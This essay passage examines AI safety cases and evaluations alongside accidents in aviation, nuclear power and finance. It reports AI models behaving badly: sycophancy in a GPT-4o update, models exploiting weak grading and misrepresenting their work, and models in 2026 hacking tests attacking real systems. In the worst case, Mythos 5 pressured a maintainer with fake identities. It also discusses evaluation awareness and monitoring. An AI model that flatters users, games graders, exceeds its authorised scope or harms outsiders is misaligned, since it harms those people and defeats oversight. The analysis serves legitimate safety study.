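CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own standard, which for financial losses was more than $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both failures were accidents. Causing one deliberately would require making a harmful change look innocent, which takes some stealth but hardly that of the most skilled humans, so the CrowdStrike case still counts against the first premise as DeepMind stated it. It doesn't show that Gemini was likely to cause such a failure, which would depend on the access Google gave it.

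The safety case did not describe that access. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered the AI model alone or also the software, memory and tools around it. The claim applied to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers wrote that if DeepMind had a model of the system it was vouching for, the paper did not provide it. They also could not find the usual supporting documents, such as a structured list of hazards with estimates of their severity.

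The reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, as in Bayes' rule. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The reviewers did not put numbers on these judgements because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective.

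The safety case also covered immediate successors to the AI model for only four months, and DeepMind did not tie that limit to measurable signs that the argument no longer held. Developers work to improve planning and situational awareness because these abilities make products more useful. Those improvements would undermine the second premise even if nobody intended harm.

The reviewers also called DeepMind's evaluations thoughtful and its decision to publish them commendable. They found the safety case more explicit about its structure and possible flaws than most public justifications for releasing an AI model. DeepMind had listed several defeaters, specific doubts that would break a step in the argument if true. It considered them important but expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they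 were acceptable.

Six people did the review over three months, each working about one day a week. They saw only published material, though DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research, yet they judged it by the standard for a release decision. DeepMind's framework supports the view that it was research, because it describes its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory. The missing documents may also exist inside the company. The objection to the first premise is stronger because it doesn't depend on access, and anyone at DeepMind could have thought of CrowdStrike.

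### What twelve frameworks leave unstated

The reviewers could challenge DeepMind's premise only because DeepMind had written it down, which few developers do. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers on how well they stated the assumptions behind their assurance processes, the measures meant to show that an AI model would not escape human control. Ten scored 10% or less. DeepMind scored highest, at 50%. It acknowledged that these processes depend on assumptions, including one about how the AI model tends to behave, but did not state the assumptions behind particular processes.

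The scores come from a rubric that researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, based on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion has seven possible scores.

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement |
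| 25% | Limited information |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not only due to an impossible standard.

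The researchers assessed only the frameworks, not whether a developer discusses its assumptions in private or follows its commitments. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned its score. Partial scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework from the company G42, which came third. The scoring is not fully independent of the DeepMind review either, since Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed to both.

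The scoring also shares a weakness with the checks it is used to criticise, because a developer earns credit for stating an assumption whether or not it is true. The bridge managers could have earned a good mark by writing "this bridge is safe if it is free of rust". They would still have been better off writing it, because an engineer who read it might have asked about fatigue.

### Tests that wear out

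Developers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Like the level transmitter at Texas City, a benchmark can give wrong readings when conditions change. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4. The company disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in its training data, and reports on Meta's Llama 2 identified a similar problem. People could then not tell from a high score alone whether a model had real ability or was familiar with the questions.

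Faults in the scoring can also distort the results. In the Fable 5.2 experiment, the model exploited known flaws in a benchmark task's grading. On another benchmark, which contains deliberate temptations, it had taken shortcuts in only about 10% of runs, roughly a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. The experimenter tentatively concluded that the two models misrepresented their work and exploited weak grading about equally often. The second benchmark alone would have made Fable 5.2 look far more honest than Opus 5.5.

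AI models often do the grading too, so they also need to be checked. According to Kumari, Anthropic cautions that an AI judge may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. When Anthropic had an AI model judge proposals for safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Grading proposals is harder than spotting a dangerous answer, but the result is a good reason to check AI judges against people before relying on them.

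Gasser and colleagues argue that every measure becomes less reliable once developers optimise for it, and that replacing one benchmark with another only delays the problem. They want each major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to measure. Calling the decline inevitable is probably too strong, since OpenAI's test of respect for warnings still ranked AI models usefully even though the models often recognised that they were being tested. Expiry dates are still a sensible precaution. OpenAI says that a test environment one generation of AI models finds realistic may look artificial to the next, and a developer who assumes that an old test still works may not notice when it stops working.

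### The developers' case

Developers know about most of these problems, and much of the evidence above comes from their own publications. In their defence, they can point to their caution near the thresholds. Anthropic kept its biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 although it thought the AI model fell short of the second weapons threshold. It also chose cybersecurity filters that it knew would block some harmless requests. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* credits OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reported that this model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and both disclosures are evidence that it was not trying only to reassure readers.

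This caution protects against some errors better than others. A margin of safety helps if a score is somewhat too low, but it helps much less if the AI model behaves differently outside the test or if the harm comes by a route that the score doesn't measure.

Developers also say that they don't rely on one kind of evidence. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make an AI model misbehave. It argues that together these provide stronger evidence than any one of them alone. That is true if they fail for different reasons, and partly they do:

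| Evidence | Does it depend on the AI model not recognising a test? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Yes | Cover only known kinds of failure |
| Real conversations continued in a simulation | Yes, though the cues are fewer | Simulated tools may give inconsistent answers |
| AI agents searching for misbehaviour | Probably, since they also build artificial situations | Can search only so many situations |
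| Monitoring of real use | Much less | Misses rare failures and those the monitors can't detect |

Evaluation awareness is therefore a source of error shared by the first three checks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Monitoring real use is the most independent check, but monitoring of public use begins only after release. OpenAI also monitors its own staff's use before release, but acknowledges that researchers' work may not resemble everyone else's.

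The third defence is that developers revise their frameworks as they learn. A framework that never changed would be worse, since nobody knows enough yet to write a final one. But Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Unless a developer explains each change, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment the developer found inconvenient.

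Some developers have begun to let outsiders test their assumptions directly. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not reward AI models for subverting oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The blogger complains that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

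## What happened at AI developers when checks passed and an assumption was false?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it, although it had done well in the company's tests. In the summer of 2026 several organisations discovered that their tests of AI models' hacking skills had affected real people and companies. Most of the evidence comes from reports the organisations wrote afterwards, with their reputations at stake.

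### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

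Before the release, OpenAI had put the update through its normal review.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Mathematics, programming, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
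| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned that work into a test that an update had to pass. The uneasy testers didn't identify the problem either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good figures and the testers' vague feeling, and it writes that it went ahead "due to the positive signals from the users".

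Those signals were probably misleading. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It now thinks that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The user trial then counted the same kind of ratings, so it measured the same approval that training had pushed the model towards.

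Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sycophantic update has a 95% chance of doing well in such a trial and an ordinary one has an 80% chance. A good result then multiplies the odds that the update is sycophantic by 95/80, an increase of about a fifth. This is worse than the rust inspections on the bridge, which didn't change the odds of fatigue.

This is the AI developer case most like the bridge. OpenAI ran the checks and relied on them, but they rested on the false premise that people benefit from the answers they like. OpenAI expected the change to be so subtle that it didn't announce the update in advance, which suggests that it sincerely believed the results. The testers' unease complicates this a little because, as before the Challenger launch, the people with doubts had less influence than those with data. But the shuttle engineers had identified the cold as the danger, while OpenAI's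 testers could say only that something seemed off, so OpenAI's managers are harder to blame for overruling them.

In its first account, published earlier in the same week, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It left out the testers' unease and its decision to release the update anyway. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that account "relatively thin" and compared the second one to a good report on a service outage. A reader of the first account would conclude that OpenAI needed better feedback from users, but the second shows that OpenAI already had a useful warning and gave it too little weight.

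OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is someone's judgement and the user trials look good. This second change is more valuable because a tester who senses a problem that the sycophancy tests would miss can now hold up a release before anyone has identified it. A third planned change, an early trial for volunteers, could repeat the original mistake if the volunteers also report only what they like.

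OpenAI also admits that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. A flattering answer can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

### Test environments that were open by mistake

Testers assess how well an AI model can hack by giving it a simulated network to break into. They usually switch off the safeguards that would block such requests from the public, to measure the model's full ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that this is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside the test.

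In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken out of a closed test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had left that environment open, so the breach had a different cause from the cases below. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

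All three incidents occurred in tests involving Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's search. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed anything.

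| AI model | Runs | Whom it affected | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 outside systems, one of them at a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, decided that it was not, and continued |
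| An internal research model | 1 | One company | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Ordinary spot checks would almost certainly have missed all six runs, which made up about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 transcripts. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives further reasons why nobody noticed. The behaviour usually began hundreds of steps into a run, and the company typically had two or three days to complete thousands of runs. The models are also supposed to attack in these tests, so the logs consist largely of attacks and standard monitoring tools flag the legitimate activity as well. The high-level alarm at Texas City had the same weakness. It was on during so many normal startups that crews had stopped responding to it.

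Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that AI models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes OpenAI as blaming a "testing environment misconfiguration".

Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to the same problem in a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company for the AI models to attack. They normally check that no real company or website has the name they choose, but their initial review missed a real website because it was little known. In a small fraction of runs, models targeted that website instead of the simulated one.

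That explanation fits the Opus 4.7 incident well, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and an unlucky choice of name can't account for all of them. The open internet connection was common to all three, and Irregular agrees that most of the problems it found came from how it controlled internet access.

Three developers had therefore depended on the same contractor, Irregular, to keep their test environments isolated. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view, and Irregular's scenarios may well have provided one, but the developers had no independent view of whether the environment was isolated. A commentary in SC Media argues that a contract stating that an environment is isolated is no substitute for evidence that it is. It recommends that testers keep a dated record of the settings used in every run, so that when they discover a fault they can tell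 each customer whether it was affected.

These incidents are a poor fit by the standard used for the bridge. The premise was false, but nobody seems to have checked it adequately. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner, which implies that this wasn't done. More discipline would probably have prevented the incidents, just as it would have caught skipped visits to the bridge. The exception is the search for the company's name. In its review, Irregular looked for the right problem and found nothing, and its engineers reasonably concluded that no such company existed.

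The false premise also misled the AI models, because Anthropic had written it into their instructions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and never reconsidered. When outside systems began responding to its actions, it assumed they were part of the exercise. The crew at Three Mile Island had similarly interpreted each new reading to fit their first diagnosis.

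Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. It accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. It is also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped. This is very weak evidence because it comes from one run, and Anthropic acknowledges that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

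Anthropic has promised to monitor its tests more closely and check its contractors more strictly. Irregular intends to work with its customers to document each test's setup and assumptions, recheck invented names before every run, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, but it had given the AI models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testers wanted to see what the models could do with the resources a human attacker would have. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained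 it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate is a poor guide to how often it would misbehave elsewhere because the runs were not independent: one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

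AISI had judged it an acceptable risk to give earlier AI models internet access, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. A mistake in the instructions only partly explains what happened. In some runs it led the model to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to finish the task, but models also exceeded the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

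This case meets the standard better than the incidents at Irregular. AISI made a risk judgement and relied on it. Unlike the bridge managers' belief about rust, which was never true, AISI's premise may have been true of one generation of AI models and false of the next, and nothing in its procedure required anyone to check it again.

The checks that worked did not depend on that premise. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28 when it detected unusual data leaving a test system, although nobody had designed it to watch the tests. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The reviewer who refused the malicious code knew nothing about the test. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

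AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, after working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tighten internet controls, monitor tests as they run and reassess how it designs them. It had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during testing. In August it had said that internet access would no longer be the default and that staff would have to justify granting it each time, whereas before July an old judgement stayed in force until someone challenged it.

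AISI's researchers also investigated how much Mythos 5 itself was to blame. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation and studied the model's actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated. This was correct in the recreated test, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

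These findings make Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents less comforting. If the AI models had attacked real systems only because Anthropic had misinformed them, correct instructions would remove most of the danger. But correct instructions may not stop a model that attacks even when it can identify the victims as real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning shows it thinks it is in a simulation. AISI (2026) adds in a blog post about the study that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

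Risk judgements about AI models may not stay accurate for long. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports AISI's announcement in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated attack. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation. The models solved it the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The simulated company had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that a real company would be as easy to attack. But it suggests that a risk judgement made when AISI started designing the simulation could have been out of date by the time the simulation was ready.

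### The release that OpenAI shelved

Tests can also stop a release. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, and afterwards promised to let bad behaviour block a release. Shelving Astra is consistent with that promise, though it is unclear whether the promise influenced the decision.

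Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the tests were right about GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never released it to the public. The tests may have been too harsh, as OpenAI's test of respect for warnings was. But a company that shelves a safe model loses money and time, and can correct the mistake later by releasing the model.

The decision shows that an AI model could fail OpenAI's tests, but not how reliably those tests detect faults. OpenAI's staff also had unusually good reason to look for this fault, because by September several organisations had reported AI models doing things they weren't authorised to do. Staff had known about the risk of sycophancy before April 2025 too, but the release process had no sycophancy test that the GPT-4o update could have failed.

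## Were the procedures really sound?

Nearly every case so far includes some poor work. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, Irregular left its test networks open to the internet, and Boeing did not disclose a test pilot's slow response. A sceptic could say that false beliefs explain very little and that these people did their jobs badly. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer who investigated the loss of a military aircraft, came close to that view. Downer argues that some accidents happen even though nobody did anything wrong by the standards of the time. Perrow blames the structure of the systems, and Michael Power and Lee Clarke argue that many audits and plans serve mainly to reassure people. If Haddon-Cave is right, institutions need more discipline, but discipline won't prevent the accidents that Downer and Perrow describe.

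### What Boeing's fatigue tests left out

Downer's argument begins with a problem that affects all testing. A test can reproduce only some features of the real world, so engineers have to choose which ones matter, and they choose by relying on theories that may themselves be wrong. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, gives the example of a bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn crop waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into living soil, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. (How close the bacterium came to release is disputed, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials.)

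Downer's main example of an epistemic accident, in which a reasonable belief turns out to be false, is the 1988 fuselage failure on Aloha Airlines Flight 243. Boeing had divided the 737's skin into panels 10 inches square, with straps along the edges, so that a tear would flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. Its engineers thought a broken engine blade would cause the worst tear, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage. The skin flapped open as intended. To test for fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design-life goal, and found no major cracks. They later tested an old airframe, and Downer reports that every result matched their calculations.

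Unlike the test fuselage, the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flown in warm, salty air, and had metal sheets that were not properly glued together. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which put extra stress on the rivets and helped cracks grow. Boeing's test reproduced only the changes in pressure, because engineers believed that the number of pressure cycles determined how fast a fuselage would fatigue. A fully realistic test would have taken decades and hundreds of aircraft.

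By 1988, however, Boeing and the FAA had more evidence than the original tests. In its 1989 report on the accident, the NTSB said that Boeing had known for years about poor bonding in early 737s and had advised airlines to inspect the joints. Boeing upgraded this advice to an alert in 1987, but the FAA required inspections of only some joints, not including the one that failed on Flight 243. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, compared with a design-life goal of 75,000. The NTSB mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage, and listed the FAA's limited order as a contributing factor.

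Downer replies that maintenance always looks messier in practice than on paper, that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that Aloha faced few if any sanctions. He also argues that experts could have seen the cracks without understanding what they meant. His reply answers the criticism of Aloha's mechanics well, but it answers the evidence about bonding less well. People could have recognised that a test on a well-bonded fuselage was a poor guide to a badly bonded one without knowing how cracks join up. The Aloha accident is therefore a convincing example of an epistemic accident if we judge the engineers who designed the 737, but a much less convincing one if we judge the people who oversaw the ageing fleet in 1987.

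The same is true of Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant overwhelmed by a tsunami in 2011. Downer suggests that its sea defences reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed them, though he acknowledges that others disagree. Regulators could not find the error by modelling the defences, because their models used the same assumption about earthquakes. But in 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site, which was designed for less than six.

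### Accidents made of small faults

Perrow's normal accidents can happen without anyone being wrong about a particular part. He argued that they are most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that people don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the collapse of its sociology department won't bring down physics. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

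Valves often stick and warning lights often fail, usually without serious consequences. But suppose a billion different combinations of such faults could each destroy a plant, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. The chance that at least one will occur that year is about 63%. Nobody can examine a billion combinations in advance, so Perrow concluded that the only sure protection is not to build certain systems.

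Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example, but it fits his theory less well than he thought. Downer points out that a normal accident should almost never happen twice, because it depends on an unlikely coincidence. Yet the crew at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake 18 months before it became the most damaging one by the Three Mile Island operators, and engineers had recognised the danger. Perrow is more persuasive about why the operators at Three Mile Island struggled to understand what was happening than about whether anyone could have warned them.

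### Checks that mainly reassure

Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't inspect a complicated activity directly, so organisations create records and controls that auditors can inspect. An audit may then show that a company has a good system for managing hazards without showing that the hazards are under control. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle. American officials, for example, drew on peacetime evacuations to plan how to evacuate cities before a nuclear attack. They had little reason to think a nuclear war would be similar, but the plans made them look prepared.

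This would explain why organisations keep paying for checks that rarely find anything important. If a company mainly wants to satisfy a regulator or an insurer, a clean report is what it needs.

Andrew Rae, who helped develop the idea of probative blindness, has studied safety audits with Ben Hutchinson and Sidney Dekker. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), they examined how reports on major accidents described earlier audits. Some audits had missed serious problems or concentrated on paperwork, while others had found problems that managers then failed to fix. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), they examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits. Most changed documents or other parts of the safety management system, and far fewer dealt directly with a physical hazard.

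The accident reports can't show how often audits fail, because nobody writes an inquiry report about an accident that an audit prevented. The study of corrective actions avoids this problem because it didn't depend on an accident. But it still can't show that the auditors overlooked something worse, and correcting a document sometimes matters, since an error in a maintenance manual can bring down an aircraft.

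A check can also reassure people even if nobody designed it to. GS Yuasa's nail test gave false comfort about the 787's battery, but the company probably ran it to learn what would happen. How people respond when a check fails is a better clue to its purpose. SVB failed its stress test and changed the assumptions, as Power and Clarke would predict. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in internal tests, which is hard to explain if the tests were only for show.

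### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005 with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case should have identified the fire risk, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

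The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In 2004, BAE Systems presented its work as finished without making clear to the ministry that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The ministry's team then wrongly classed the risk of fire from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly.

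The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. To use invented numbers, if a certain kind of fire destroys one aircraft every 400,000 flying hours on average, a fleet still has a 37% chance of flying 400,000 hours without one. The Nimrod had also changed. In 1979 engineers added a cooling system that used more hot ducting, and in 1982 they added air-to-air refuelling, so the earliest flights had not tested the combination that probably destroyed XV230.

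Haddon-Cave's case that the work was bad is very strong, and it doesn't depend on knowing about the fire, since anyone could have counted the open hazards in 2004. But the false belief helps explain why the work was so bad, because people who are sure that an aircraft is safe have little reason to search hard for ways it could burn. Stricter rules might have forced somebody to finish the hazard list and look at the duct, or people might have completed the list with the same indifference.

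### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators always know the outcome of the events they examine. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how much this kind of knowledge can affect judgement. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. People who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those who had been told that the British won put it at about 57%. Telling people that a different outcome had occurred raised their estimate of that outcome instead. In a further experiment, he asked participants to answer as if they didn't know the result, and they still overestimated how predictable it had been.

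Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect on blame in 1995. They asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a possible flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. When they told other people that the flood had happened, most thought the city had been negligent not to take the same precautions. Some of the harsh verdicts in accident reports probably reflect this bias, but it can't account for the 40% of hazards that BAE Systems left open.

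Selection is a separate problem, and more careful reading won't solve it. Suppose regulators approve 1,000 designs and five later fail. A researcher reads the five inquiry reports and finds an unsupported premise in every one, which looks like proof that the review procedure is useless. But if 400 of the 995 successful designs also rested on an unsupported premise, only 5 in 405 such designs failed, or about 1.2%. Rejecting them all would have prevented five failures at the cost of 400 sound designs. (Researchers at Berkeley did study organisations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, but a study of successes alone has the same fault in reverse.)

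Commercial aviation provides the best evidence that such procedures can work. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated the worldwide risk at about one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Between 1968 and 1977, it was one per 350,000, about 39 times higher. Large aircraft belong to Perrow's most dangerous category, and manufacturers and airlines rely on the kinds of tests, audits and hazard grades that failed in the cases above. This improvement would be very hard to explain if most of those checks were only for show.

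Downer attributes much of aviation's reliability to what engineers learned from earlier crashes and to their reluctance to change designs that had worked, rather than to the industry's checks alone. Two de Havilland Comets broke up within four months in 1954 before investigators found that stress was concentrating at the corners of their square windows. Manufacturers were later slow to replace aluminium with composite materials because they would have lost the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft takes fifty to seventy years. Downer therefore expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative systems. The 787's lithium-ion battery and the MAX's MCAS fit that prediction, since each was a new feature on an otherwise well-understood kind of machine.

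### Culture and rules at AI developers

AI developers have much less experience to draw on, and some of their own staff think the companies also do poor work. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, criticized the company in more detail in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

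Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the reports on 12 major launches. In passages that thezvi quotes, he writes that as far as he knows he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he writes. He thinks the approach worked for chatbots but is too dangerous for AI agents that can act on their own.

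According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier supports the claim that OpenAI sometimes holds models back. But these replies, as reported, don't address Robinson's complaint about missing expertise. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Robinson, called that part of the criticism "substantial and correct".

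Robinson asks for two changes, which address different kinds of failure. The first is to bring in expertise from other fields and build in redundancy. In an NPR interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he describes a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box and other safeguards that catch the mistake. Such redundancy protects against careless work like that on the Nimrod, but it offers little protection if every safeguard rests on the same false premise, as the four approvals did in the earlier example.

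The second change is new science to ensure that AI models behave safely when nobody is watching. Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that developers don't know how to do this, however hard they try. This claim is much closer to Downer's view. Experienced nuclear engineers could not supply the missing knowledge, but they could help developers recognise how much they were taking for granted.

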